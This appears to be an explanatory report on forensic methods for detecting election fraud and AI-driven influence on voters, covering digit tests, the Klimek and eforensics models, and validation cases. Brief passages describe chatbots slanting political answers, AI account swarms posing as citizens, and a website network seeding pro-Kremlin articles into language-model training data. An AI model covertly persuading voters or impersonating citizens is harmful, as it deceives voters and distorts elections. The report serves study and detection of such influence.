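# Forensic methods for detecting AI-driven influence on election outcomes

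## What has to be detected: from an AI system's output to a changed result

Election forensics uses statistical tests to look for signs of fraud or error in returns, the official vote and turnout figures that authorities publish, usually by precinct. The tests are suited to wrongdoing such as stuffing ballot boxes, inventing turnout or rewriting totals. An AI system, such as a chatbot, a network of automated accounts or the software that orders a social media feed, could instead change what millions of people read and hear before they vote. Some of them might then vote differently or stay at home. Detecting that influence afterwards is a separate problem from detecting fraud, and in several respects a harder one.

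### Tampering with the count and influence on voters

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a declassified US intelligence assessment, defines election influence as overt and covert efforts by foreign governments to affect an election, including by trying to sway voters and their preferences. Election interference is the subset of these efforts that targets the technical side of an election: registering voters, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results. Both definitions cover attempts by foreign governments. For detection, it is more useful to define influence more narrowly, as a change in whether or how people vote that is caused by content that reached them, when the ballots are honest and the count is correct. A domestic party, a software company or a foreign state can all exert this kind of influence.

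If an official adds 50 ballots for candidate A in a precinct where 1,000 people vote, the returns no longer match what the voters did, and the mismatch might show up in the signed voter list or in an implausible turnout figure. If five voters instead switch from B to A after conversations with a chatbot, each still marks her ballot as she intends. The scanner reads it correctly, a hand recount gives the same total, and the voter list balances. There is no discrepancy to find because the influence occurred before the ballots were marked. Because the ballot is secret, nothing connects any of the five votes with what the voter had read.

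The National Intelligence Council judged that a foreign actor would have difficulty manipulating election processes at scale without being detected through intelligence on the actors, monitoring around voting systems, or audits of electronic results and paper backups. Intelligence on the actors might also expose a persuasion campaign. Even a well-run audit would not, because the influenced votes would appear in both the paper and electronic records, and the totals would match.

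Official statements are easy to misread on this point. CSIS's *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that documents released by the US government about Chinese influence efforts give no evidence of any changed votes in the 2020 election. This finding answers a question about the security of voting machines, so it is about the vote count and does not address whether any voter changed her mind.

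### Three forms of AI influence

The easiest case to picture is a widely used chatbot whose answers favor one side, which it might do by putting certain facts first or by making an outright recommendation. Just before the November 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. This can happen without the company that runs the chatbot intending it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites that has few human readers and repeats its articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them as training data for language models.

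Plain errors can also matter. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an audit by the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene, who tested chatbots and AI search summaries with practical questions about voting. Most answers about when, where and how to vote, and about who may vote, were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but the models did consistently worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Such errors need not favour anyone, but they could lower turnout more among Spanish speakers, which could help one side if Spanish speakers vote differently from other citizens.

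How many voters a politically slanted chatbot could reach depends on what counts as exposure, that is, whether and how much a voter met the content in question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, in which 8 per cent were using chatbots for information about the midterms, while about half of adults use chatbots for something. Bode and Groome similarly report that political questions made up between 5 and 18 per cent of queries in two datasets of logged conversations, and that users asked for facts much more often than for advice on whom to vote for. Eight per cent is a fair figure for people who knowingly asked chatbots about the election. Covert persuasion could reach more people, up to closer to half of adults, because political content can slip into conversations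 that people began for some other purpose.

Large numbers of AI-run accounts can also pose as citizens. They can keep stable identities and coordinate toward a shared aim while varying what they write, so that readers mistake a fake majority for a real one.

A ranking algorithm, the software that chooses which posts a feed shows and in what order, counts as AI under the OECD definition used in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), even though it writes nothing. That definition covers systems that generate recommendations as well as those that generate content. Any influence would come from the selection of posts, all of which may be true and written by real people. A researcher could therefore check every post and find nothing wrong. To detect the influence, the researcher would need to examine which users saw which posts, and the platform holds that record.

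### The causal chain

An AI system's output can change who wins an election only if several things happen in turn. Voters must encounter the output, and it must shift their attitudes. That shift must then change how they vote or whether they vote. Finally, enough votes must move in the same direction, in places where they count, to reverse the result. Each step can fail, and proof that one happened does not prove that the next did.

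Political scientists have long treated receiving a message as a separate step that must come before accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from John Zaller and point out that most research on AI persuasion tests only acceptance. In a laboratory, experimenters show participants the message and often pay them to sit through it, whereas a campaign has to win voters' attention and often fails.

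Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, shows why investigators can't infer an effect on voters from the number of posts alone. Schroeder and colleagues recount that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

Exposure is central to Simon and Altay's wider sceptical case. They argue that a false story has no effect until someone sees it, and that during a campaign it competes with many other messages for a fixed amount of attention. This seems right for content that has to find an audience, but the argument is weaker for a chatbot that people already consult or a feed they already scroll. In those cases, the doubt is about the later steps, between exposure and a changed result.

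A measured change in what people believe is weak evidence of a change in votes. Voters' party loyalties often go back to early life, and Simon and Altay, who are among the sceptics, cite research in which new information moves beliefs slightly in the expected direction but seldom produces lasting changes in attitude or behaviour. Their clearest example is fact-checks, which reliably correct false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote.

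AI can influence an election without changing voters' attitudes. For example, a voter loses her vote if she goes to the polls on the wrong day because a chatbot gave her the wrong date. A survey of political attitudes would not detect this.

### The counterfactual result

A claim that influence changed an election compares the actual result with the counterfactual result, the one the election would have had without the influence. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual result, so they have to estimate it, and the margin of victory determines how accurate the estimate must be.

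In a hypothetical contest with 10 million voters, A beats B by 5,020,000 votes to 4,980,000, a margin of 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. If AI influence had moved 0.3 per cent of voters, or 30,000 people, from B to A, it would have changed the margin by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 points, because each switch took a vote from B and gave one to A. Without those switches, B would have won by 5,010,000 to 4,990,000. If A had instead won by 2 points, A would still have won by 1.4 points without the same 30,000 switches.

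If a net share *s* of voters switches to the winner, the margin grows by 2*s*, so the influence decided the election only if 2*s* is larger than the winner's actual margin. Keeping voters at home changes the margin about half as much as getting them to switch. If 30,000 supporters of B abstain, B loses 30,000 votes and A gains none, so the margin moves by roughly 0.3 points instead of 0.6.

The election result depends on the net shift in votes. If one AI system moves 1 per cent of voters from B to A and another moves 0.7 per cent from A to B, the net shift is only 0.3 per cent, even though many more voters were persuaded. The net shift equals the share of voters exposed multiplied by the net proportion of them who switch. If 8 per cent of voters saw the content, nearly 4 in every 100 of them would have to switch to produce a shift of 0.3 per cent. If half of all voters saw it, 6 in every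 1,000 would be enough. A system with a very wide reach could therefore tip a close election even if its effect on each user were too weak for the user to notice or a small study to detect.

When voters elect a parliament by district or a president by state, the national margin may not determine who wins. A shift in votes too small to matter nationally can still change the result if it happens in a few close districts or states.

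### Statistical terms

Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. A candidate whose share rises from 50 to 50.3 per cent gains 0.3 percentage points, which is a 0.6 per cent increase in her share. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If A's share averages 50 per cent across precincts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the shares follow a bell curve, about two thirds of precincts lie between 40 and 60 per cent. Researchers also measure changes in attitude in standard deviations, so that they can compare studies with different questionnaires.

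An estimate varies from one sample to another, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true value. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who talked with a chatbot that argued for a pro-immigration policy ended up 0.363 points more favourable on a five-point scale than people who watched an unrelated video. The standard error was 0.027, so the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.42. Because zero is far outside this interval, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

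Estimates for a whole election are rarely this precise. Suppose a study of the contest between A and B estimated that AI influence added 0.6 points to A's margin, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.4 points. Since A won by 0.4 points, the study would be compatible with no influence, influence too small to change the winner, and influence that decided the election.

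A false positive is a test result that indicates fraud or influence where there was none. A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate will flag about 50 of 1,000 precincts in a clean election, and anyone who wants to dispute the result could cite those flags as evidence.

### Three questions that people confuse

Whether manipulation occurred, whether it moved votes, and whether it decided the election are separate questions. In public argument, people often assume that manipulation decided the election because it occurred, or that none occurred because no one can tell whether it decided the election. The distinction matters in practice when a court has to rule on whether an election stands, as in Romania in 2024.

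The US assessment of the 2020 election deals only with whether manipulation occurred. The National Intelligence Council had high confidence that Russian state organisations ran influence operations against Joe Biden's candidacy. The assessment's scope note excludes any judgement of the effect on the outcome, because intelligence agencies study foreign actors and do not analyse American public opinion. The assessment is therefore not evidence that the operations affected the outcome or that they did not.

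*The Initial Report in a Nutshell* (2024), from Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, summarizes the findings of a public inquiry into the 2019 and 2021 general elections. The Commission found that foreign interference occurred in both elections, but that officials properly registered and counted the votes and the Liberal Party would have governed even without the interference. The interference may have affected the result in a small number of ridings (electoral districts), but the Commission could not be certain.

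Sometimes even the question of whether manipulation occurred can be only partly answered. Hogue (2025), the inquiry's commissioner, concluded in *Final Report* that the Conservative Party appeared to have been the target of a disinformation campaign in 2021, but that the evidence did not establish a definite link to China. Whether a campaign existed, who ran it and what effect it had are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Hogue had access to unredacted intelligence documents and heard more than 150 witnesses. Such evidence can reveal who did what, but to determine whether the results changed in the doubtful ridings, the inquiry would also have needed an estimate of how many votes had moved in each one, precise enough to compare with the margin there.

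## How statistical tests on vote counts work

A researcher testing vote counts for fraud first specifies the pattern she expects from a clean election. She then measures how far the reported counts depart from it and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a departure. If chance would rarely do so, the result is an anomaly, but it is evidence of fraud only if the expected pattern was right. In *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, a report for the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) call these expected patterns "largely heuristic" because voting has no laws like those of physics from which to derive them. As a result, nobody knows how often the tests raise false alarms or miss real fraud.

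Analysts who run forensic tests on vote counts treat the reported returns as correct unless they find an anomaly, which favors whoever reported the results. In a risk-limiting audit, by contrast, officials treat the reported outcome as wrong until a random sample of paper ballots supports it. When returns pass a forensic test, it means only that the test did not detect the particular kind of anomaly it checks for.

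### Last digits

Suppose a candidate receives 273 votes at a polling station. Small changes in turnout could have made it 271 or 278, so the last digit is close to random. Over many stations, about a tenth of the counts should end in each digit from 0 to 9.

An official who invents a vote total has to make up the last digit himself, and people are bad at making up random numbers. *What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) draws on laboratory experiments in which people tried to do so. Participants favoured some numerals over others, even when they had incentives to randomise properly. They repeated digits too rarely, wrote too many pairs of neighbouring digits such as 3 and 4, and avoided pairs of digits further apart. In honest counts, the last two digits should be identical 10 per cent of the time, neighbours 20 per cent (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours) and further apart the remaining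 70 per cent.

Researchers usually use a chi-square test to judge whether a set of digits is too uneven. For each digit, they take the difference between its observed and expected counts, square it, and divide by the expected count. They then add up the ten results. With 1,000 precincts, each last digit should appear about 100 times. If 0 and 5 appear 140 times each and the other eight digits 90 times each, the sum is 40. In honest returns, the sum would exceed 17 only about 5 per cent of the time, so a sum of 40 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

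The last-digit test needs only a list of vote counts, which makes it useful in countries that publish little else. Its main assumption is that each last digit, from 0 to 9, is about equally likely when counts haven't been manipulated. Beber and Scacco show that this holds for a wide range of vote distributions, except when the counts all lie within a very narrow range, are mostly tiny, or cluster at a fixed maximum.

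The last-digit test catches only fraud in which someone makes up the tally. If officials put 100 extra ballots in the box and then count everything correctly, a tally of 273 becomes 373 and the last digit stays the same. The test also misses tallies made up with a random number generator. The Venice Commission's report warns that a skilled adversary can make false results pass any given set of tests, and cites a case in which the digits matched the expected pattern so perfectly that two researchers took the match itself as a deliberate signature.

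### Second digits and Benford's law

Benford's law describes the digits of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns. Small leading digits are more common than large ones. The share of numbers that start with *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1 per cent for 1 and 4.6 per cent for 9. Second digits follow a much flatter distribution. The probability that the second digit is *d* is the sum of log₁₀(1 + 1/(10*k* + *d*)) over *k* from 1 to 9, which falls from 12.0 per cent for 0 to 8.5 per cent for 9. The average second digit is 4.187.

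Election researchers use the second digit because precinct size largely fixes the first. Pericchi and Torres (2012), in *Quick Anomaly Detection by the Newcomb–Benford Law*, point out that polling machines serving about 400 voters or fewer distort first-digit frequencies heavily but second-digit frequencies far less. As with last digits, the researcher needs only vote counts, and she uses a chi-square test to compare the observed and expected frequencies.

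Honest precinct counts need not follow Benford's law. The law generally suits numbers that span several orders of magnitude and have no upper limit, but election authorities usually cap the size of precincts. If 600 people vote in each precinct and a candidate wins between 40 and 60 per cent, all her counts lie between 240 and 360, so they all start with 2 or 3. If her support is mostly close to 50 per cent, the counts cluster around 300, and the common second digits are 8, 9, 0 and 1. These digits reflect the size of the precincts and the closeness of the race. Mixing precincts of different sizes partly smooths out the pattern, to a degree that depends on the country's electoral geography.

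Ordinary political behaviour also affects the distribution of second digits. In *A Guide to Election Forensics*, Hicken and Mebane (2017) report extensive evidence that it changes with strategic voting, in which supporters of a hopeless candidate switch to one who can win. The test's result can also depend on the level at which officials add up the votes. In *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2012), the second-digit test cast doubt on the 2004 results when applied to counts from individual voting machines, but not when applied to totals for whole voting centres.

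Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, did much to develop the test, but *Sociophysics in the mexican case* (2014) quotes him as saying that the claim that deviations from Benford's law indicate fraud "generally fails". Work on digits continues, and *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) focuses on pairs of final digits instead of leading digits.

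### Round percentages

If the authorities want 70 per cent for the ruling party, a local official can alter the count until the party's share is 70.0 or 70.1 per cent. When many officials do this, the returns contain a spike at 70. Officials may want the spike to be noticed. *Detecting Election Fraud from Irregularities in Vote-Share Distributions* (Rozenas 2017) describes a theory in which local agents falsify results conspicuously to signal loyalty to the government.

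The simplest version of the test rounds each precinct's share to a whole number and counts how many end in 0 or 5. Hicken and Mebane give the expected proportion in a clean election as 0.2, since two of the ten digits qualify. Rozenas shows that honest elections also have spikes in the unrounded shares, so researchers should be careful when interpreting them.

A vote share is one whole number divided by another, and simple fractions can arise in more ways than complicated ones. In a precinct with 1,000 voters, a party can get exactly 50 per cent in 500 ways: 1 vote out of 2, 2 out of 4, and so on up to 500 out of 1,000. It can get exactly 63.9 per cent in only one way, with 639 votes out of 1,000. In general, with *n* voters, a fraction whose denominator in lowest terms is *m* can arise in *n*/*m* ways, rounded down.

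Those ways are not all equally likely, but the effect persists under more realistic conditions. Rozenas gives the example of a precinct of 1,000 people in which each person votes with probability 0.5 and each voter supports the party with probability 0.59. The party is about seven times as likely to get exactly 60 per cent as exactly 59, even though 59 per cent is its expected share. Sixty per cent is three fifths, so it can occur whenever the number of votes is a multiple of 5, while 59 per cent requires a multiple of 100.

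Rozenas's resampled kernel density method estimates how many round vote shares an honest election would produce and counts only the surplus. He first fits smooth curves to the returns to describe how underlying turnout and support vary from precinct to precinct. From these curves he simulates the whole election 1,000 times, using the real number of registered voters in each precinct and drawing whole numbers of votes, so the simulated returns include the spikes at round shares that occur without fraud. He then compares a very finely smoothed histogram of the real shares with the simulated ones at 1,001 evenly spaced points. Where the real histogram is higher than all 1,000 simulations, he treats the surplus precincts as suspicious.

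In Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the tallest spike in the distribution of precinct vote shares for United Russia, the ruling party, was at exactly 50 per cent, but its height was within the range the simulations produced. Spikes exceeded that range at 75 and 85 per cent and at several points above 90. The method marked 0.94 per cent of precincts as suspicious.

The method requires the number of registered voters, the turnout and the party's votes in every precinct. It assumes that underlying support varies smoothly, so a country would not have hundreds of precincts where true support is exactly 75 per cent. This assumption is plausible, but the method cannot detect fraud that doesn't produce a round percentage, such as when an official adds 20 points to his party's share and reports 73.4 per cent.

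### What stuffing does to a precinct

Ballot stuffing leaves a different trace because it changes turnout and vote share together. For example, if 600 of a precinct's 1,000 eligible voters vote and 300 of them choose candidate A, turnout is 60 per cent and A's share is 50 per cent. If someone then adds 100 ballots marked for A, the box holds 700 ballots, 400 of them for A, so turnout rises to 70 per cent and A's share to 57.1 per cent. The table continues the series until a ballot has been cast in every non-voter's name.

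| Ballots added for A | Turnout | A's share of votes cast | log((*N* − *W*)/*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 70% | 57.1% | 0.41 |
| 200 | 80% | 62.5% | 0.00 |
| 300 | 90% | 66.7% | −0.41 |
| 400 | 100% | 70.0% | −0.85 |

On a chart with turnout along the bottom and A's share up the side, stuffing moves the precinct up and to the right. If officials instead take 100 votes from A's opponents and give them to A, turnout stays at 60 per cent while A's share rises to 66.7 per cent, so the precinct moves straight up. Stuffing alone can't bring this precinct to 100 per cent for A, because the 300 opposition votes are still in the box. A precinct that reports full turnout and a unanimous vote must also have lost any opposition votes it had.

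The second row of the table does not prove stuffing. The precinct would report the same figures if A's campaign, or a chatbot, had persuaded 100 supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### Fingerprints and the model of Klimek and colleagues

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, developed a test for ballot stuffing across a whole country. They plot a fingerprint, a two-way histogram that shows how many precincts reported each combination of turnout and winner's share. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) explains that the precincts should form one round or oval cloud if turnout and support are unrelated. Stuffing in many precincts raises both turnout and the winner's share, which smears the cloud towards the upper right.

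Klimek and colleagues plotted precincts by turnout and the winner's share of the vote. In most of the countries they plotted, the precincts clustered around a typical turnout and share. In Russia and Uganda, the cluster stretched towards higher values of both, and a second cluster appeared where both approach 100 per cent. In Russia's 2011 election, that second cluster included roughly 3,000 precincts where every vote went to United Russia, and their electorates totalled more than two million people.

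They also tried to measure the distortion with a single number for each precinct, the logarithmic vote rate log((*N* − *W*)/*W*), where *N* is the number of eligible voters and *W* is the number who voted for the winner. The rate is zero when half the electorate backs the winner, positive when less than half does, and negative when more than half does. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper or lower limit, and in most countries its distribution across precincts is close to a bell curve. Stuffing lowers the rate, as the last column of the table shows.

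A researcher can therefore check whether the distribution is lopsided or has unusually heavy tails. Klimek and colleagues found that Russia and Uganda stood out, but how much depended on whether they used precincts, districts or regions. The formula also fails when every eligible voter backs the winner, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. They had to leave out 324 Russian units from 2012 that reported 100 per cent turnout and every vote for the winner, which are surely among the most suspicious. For both reasons, they built a simulation of fraud instead of relying on this measure.

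The simulation creates an artificial election, precinct by precinct:

1. It takes the real number of eligible voters, *N*.
2. It draws an honest turnout, *a*, and an honest share for the winner, *v*, from two separate bell curves. Each curve is centred on the most common value in the real returns, because fraud would pull the average upwards. Its width comes from precincts on the low side of the peak, where stuffing should have had the least effect.
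3. With probability *f*ᵢ, it applies incremental fraud. It draws a number *x* between 0 and 1, turns that fraction of the non-voters into votes for the winner, and moves a fraction *x*^α of the opposition's votes to the winner.
4. With probability *f*ₑ, it applies extreme fraud, which works in the same way but with a fraction close to 1.

After incremental fraud, the winner's total is

*W* = *N* [*av* + *x*(1 − *a*) + *x*^α(1 − *v*)*a*].

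The terms in the bracket stand for honest votes, stuffed ballots and stolen votes. In the precinct with 1,000 voters, *a* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.5. Stuffing 100 ballots accounts for a quarter of the 400 non-voters, so *x* is 0.25. The exponent α sets how much theft accompanies the stuffing. At 2.3, which Klimek and colleagues estimated for Russia in 2011, officials would also steal about 12 of the 300 opposition votes. At 0.31, their estimate for Uganda, they would steal about 195. Under extreme fraud, with *x* at 0.95 and the Russian exponent, the precinct would report 98 per cent turnout and about 97 per cent for the winner, which puts it in the corner cluster.

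To estimate *f*ᵢ and *f*ₑ for a real election, Klimek and colleagues ran the simulation with every combination of the two values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, while also varying α. They kept the combination whose distribution of winner's shares was closest to the real one, repeated the search 100 times and averaged the results.

| Election | *f*ᵢ (incremental) | *f*ₑ (extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia 2011, parliament | 0.64 | 0.033 |
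| Russia 2012, president | 0.39 | 0.021 |
| Uganda, president | 0.49 | 0.011 |
| Switzerland, parliament | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0.64 means that the artificial election looks most like the real one when 64 per cent of units have some incremental fraud. This is the share of units affected, not the share of votes that were false, so a unit with a few added ballots counts as much as one with hundreds. In the same election, Rozenas marked only 0.94 per cent of precincts as suspicious. The two estimates can both be right, because his method finds only shares that officials adjusted to a round figure, and he regards his estimate as a probable lower bound.

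For each unit, the model requires the number of eligible voters, the number of valid votes and the winner's votes. Klimek and colleagues used countries that publish these figures for units averaging no more than 5,000 people. For Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, they had only units averaging more than 20,000. The fitted values stayed fairly stable when they merged units. Even with Russia reduced to about 85 regions, *f*ᵢ was more than ten standard deviations above zero. But merging can disguise the type of fraud. If one polling station in a district reports a fabricated unanimous vote and the others report accurate counts, the district's total looks like incremental fraud.

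The model assumes that, without fraud, turnout and support for the winner follow bell curves and are unrelated. Klimek and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold everywhere. Canada's fingerprint has two clusters because Quebec votes differently from the other provinces, although the fitted fraud values there were close to zero. Finland's is smeared in two directions, which they attribute to voter mobilisation around a populist party. They accept that such differences can affect *f*ᵢ but argue that they cannot account for *f*ₑ. That seems fair, because a good campaign to get supporters to the polls can raise turnout and vote share together, while thousands of units with full turnout and a unanimous vote are hard to explain without fraud. A high *f*ᵢ is therefore much weaker evidence of fraud than a high *f*ₑ.

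### Sorting precincts with eforensics

Klimek and colleagues estimate how common fraud was in an election as a whole. Mebane's model, eforensics, adds an estimate for each precinct. *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) explains how it works. Eforensics is a mixture model, which treats the returns as a blend from precincts with no fraud, incremental fraud and extreme fraud, without labels showing which precincts belong to which group. It is also Bayesian. The researcher starts with a broad range of possible values for each unknown quantity, and the data narrow the range, so the results are probabilities.

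Each precinct has a true turnout τ and a true share ν for the leading party, neither of which anyone can observe. If fraud occurred, a fraction *m* of the non-voters became manufactured votes for the leader, and a fraction *s* of the opposition's votes became stolen votes. The figures that officials report, as proportions of all eligible voters, are then

abstention = (1 − τ)(1 − *m*)

leader's votes = τν + *m*(1 − τ) + *s*τ(1 − ν).

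In a clean precinct *m* and *s* are both zero. Under incremental fraud they are moderate, and under extreme fraud they are large.

The stuffed precinct shows why this is difficult. Officials report 700 votes, 400 of them for the leader, so abstention is 0.3 and the leader's proportion is 0.4. True turnout could have been 70 per cent and true support 57.1 per cent, with no fraud. True turnout could also have been 60 per cent and true support 50 per cent, with *m* at 0.25. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, so telling them apart requires returns from other precincts. If most precincts have about 60 per cent turnout and 50 per cent support, incremental fraud becomes the more probable label for a precinct with 70 per cent turnout and 57 per cent support. If those higher figures are common, the precinct probably counts as clean.

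A precinct's label therefore depends on which other precincts the researcher compares it with. Ferrari and colleagues let true turnout, true support and the size of the fraud vary with the characteristics of each place. A researcher can, for example, allow each province its own typical turnout, so that a province with genuinely high turnout does not look fraudulent. Without such adjustments, the model can classify real differences between places as fraud.

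For each precinct, the *eforensics* software gives the probability of each of the three classes and the most probable class. It can also estimate the number of fraudulent votes. Mebane (2024), in *Election Forensics*, applied the model to Uganda's 2011 presidential election, with separate baselines for each province. The model placed 3,921 of the 23,827 polling stations in the incremental class and 447 in the extreme class. It estimated that about 313,000 of the leader's 5.4 million votes were fraudulent, with about 225,000 manufactured and the rest stolen.

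Mebane's model needs only three numbers from each precinct: eligible voters, votes cast and votes for the leader. Its fraud labels rest on the strong assumption that only fraud would produce precincts that the clean part of the model fits badly. Mebane calls whatever the equations classify as fraud "eforensics-frauds", and accepts that voters' strategic behaviour can make the estimates ambiguous. *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Walker and Huseman, 2026) cites critics who describe a test in which the model found fraud in simulated returns that contained none. The model also allows only one party to gain from fraud, so the researcher has to choose the suspected beneficiary before running it.

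## How vote-count tests have performed on known fraud and on clean elections

A fraud test can miss real fraud or flag fraud where there was none. To measure these errors, researchers need independent knowledge of whether anyone tampered with the votes. Such knowledge is scarce because people who rig elections hide what they did, and nobody can prove that a disputed election was perfectly clean. The best evidence comes from a few unusual cases, including an experiment with observers in Moscow and a town where people photographed the ballot bags.

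### Observers at randomly chosen stations in Moscow

For Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. Because the assignment was random, voters at the observed and unobserved stations should have had the same political views on average. A systematic gap between the two groups' results would therefore point to fraud by officials at the unobserved stations.

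Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* reports that United Russia officially won 46.6 per cent in the city and that the presence of observers lowered its share by 10.8 percentage points. In the abstract, which Election Updates reproduces, the researchers put the party's true share "at least" 11 points below the official figure. "At least" is sensible because observers may not have stopped all the fraud even where they were present.

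The experiment confirms large-scale fraud in an election that both the fingerprint model and the round-percentage test had flagged. It also allows a rough check on a purely statistical estimate of the fraud's size. Zakharov (2012), in *2011 Russian legislative elections*, cites Sergey Shpilkin's calculation that 12 million votes nationwide, or 18 per cent of all votes cast, were fraudulent. If ballot stuffing explained the whole gap in Moscow, about 17 per cent of the votes reported there would be false, because taking 16.8 of every 100 votes away from United Russia lowers its share from 46.6 to 35.8 per cent. If officials had instead moved votes to United Russia from other parties, the figure would be 10.8 per cent. Shpilkin's estimate covers all of Russia rather than Moscow alone, so the closeness of 17 and 18 may be luck, but his estimate was at least of the right order.

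The experiment gives an average effect but does not identify which of the other 3,008 stations had fraud, so researchers cannot use it to check a test's result at each station or to count how many honest stations the test would have flagged.

### Ballot bags in Vlasikha

*Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) uses much better records from a much smaller election. Vlasikha, a closed town near Moscow that serves the headquarters of Russia's missile force, elected its council over three days in September 2024. On the first two evenings, officials at nine polling stations sealed the day's ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe. Makarov, who is a member of the town's election commission, and Podlazov later compared photographs and videos of the bags being sealed and opened. At seven stations, the sealing tape or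 the area around it had changed. At one of the seven, someone had swapped the whole bag for a duplicate with the same serial number and forged signatures.

Their statistical evidence came from the order of the ballots. Officials read the votes aloud one ballot at a time, and observers recorded the sequence. When real voters' ballots mix in a box, votes for any one candidate come up in short, irregular runs, whereas a prepared stack produces a long run of identical ballots. For each station, Podlazov and Makarov calculated the probability of getting a run as long as the longest one by chance, and the probability of getting so few switches between ballots with and without a vote for a given candidate. At station 220, the count included three packs of identical ballots, all for the same five pro-government candidates. The packs totaled 129 ballots, the same number as in the bag from the first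 day.

The physical and statistical evidence agreed at eight of the nine stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, station 220, the photographs were inconclusive. The match at station 217 is weaker than the others because the station passed the original tests and failed only after Podlazov and Makarov refined them to use ballots marked for all five leading candidates together. One honest station is also far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

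Vlasikha is strong evidence for tests on ballot order, which authorities do not normally publish, but it provides little evidence about tests on precinct totals. It also shows a limit of the Moscow design, which compares observed and unobserved stations. Observers watched the Vlasikha stations almost continuously by day, but the swaps happened at night, so such a comparison could have found no difference there and missed the fraud.

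### Faked tallies in a laboratory

*Detecting election fraud*, by Mack and Stoetzer, describes a laboratory experiment in which the researchers knew exactly which numbers were false. The 104 participants received real results from 90 polling stations in Canada's 2008 federal election and altered them to make a chosen party win. The required margin of victory was up to 5 points for some participants, and 10 to 20 or 40 to 50 points for others. Participants earned money for altering the results inconspicuously.

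The last-digit test caught 21 per cent of the manipulations overall, but only one of the 26 (about 4 per cent) in the group with the smallest victories. This made it close to useless for small frauds, since a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag honest returns about as often.

Participants chose last digits unevenly and avoided 0 and 5, so the psychological assumption behind the test was correct. But many didn't need to invent last digits. Some changed the counts at only a few important stations, some altered just the leading digit, and some swapped their party's totals with the winner's, which leaves the digits unchanged.

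### Russia 2021, Turkey 2023, Georgia 2024 and Venezuela 2024

For Russia's parliamentary election of September 2021, the ballot-stuffing model finds signs of stuffing at 49 per cent of polling stations. Removing the statistical anomalies would cut United Russia's share from about 50 per cent to about 30. Independent evidence makes extensive fraud credible. *RED*, a paper presenting a dataset of Russian election results, cites observational and experimental studies of fraud and voter intimidation in the country. But this evidence does not confirm a correction of 20 points, and the Moscow experiment was ten years old by the time of this election.

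The statistical signs of ballot stuffing are much weaker in Turkey. Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner (2023), in *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings*, estimated that stuffing may have affected 2.4 per cent of ballot boxes in the first round, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and 1.9 per cent in the run-off. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for 2018 was 8.5 per cent.

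They also found that in areas with only one or two ballot boxes, large swings towards President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in the two weeks between the rounds were much more common than large swings towards his rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. If swings in the two directions had followed the same distribution, Erdoğan would have had about 342,000 fewer votes, or 0.64 per cent of the total. He won the run-off by 4.36 percentage points, so the difference would not have changed the winner.

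Klimek and colleagues give this estimate a standard deviation of only 4,900 votes, but it is less certain than that suggests, mainly because honest swings may not have been symmetrical. For example, a village where neighbours vote together might change sides between rounds without any fraud.

Independent evidence of tampering is stronger for Turkey's 2017 referendum than for its 2023 election. According to *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*, international observers reported obstruction at polling stations in 2017, and unverified videos appeared to show officials stuffing ballot boxes. For 2023, Klimek and colleagues report that the main state television channel gave Erdoğan almost 33 hours of airtime and Kılıçdaroğlu 32 minutes. That imbalance is evidence of influence on voters, which tests for ballot stuffing are not designed to measure.

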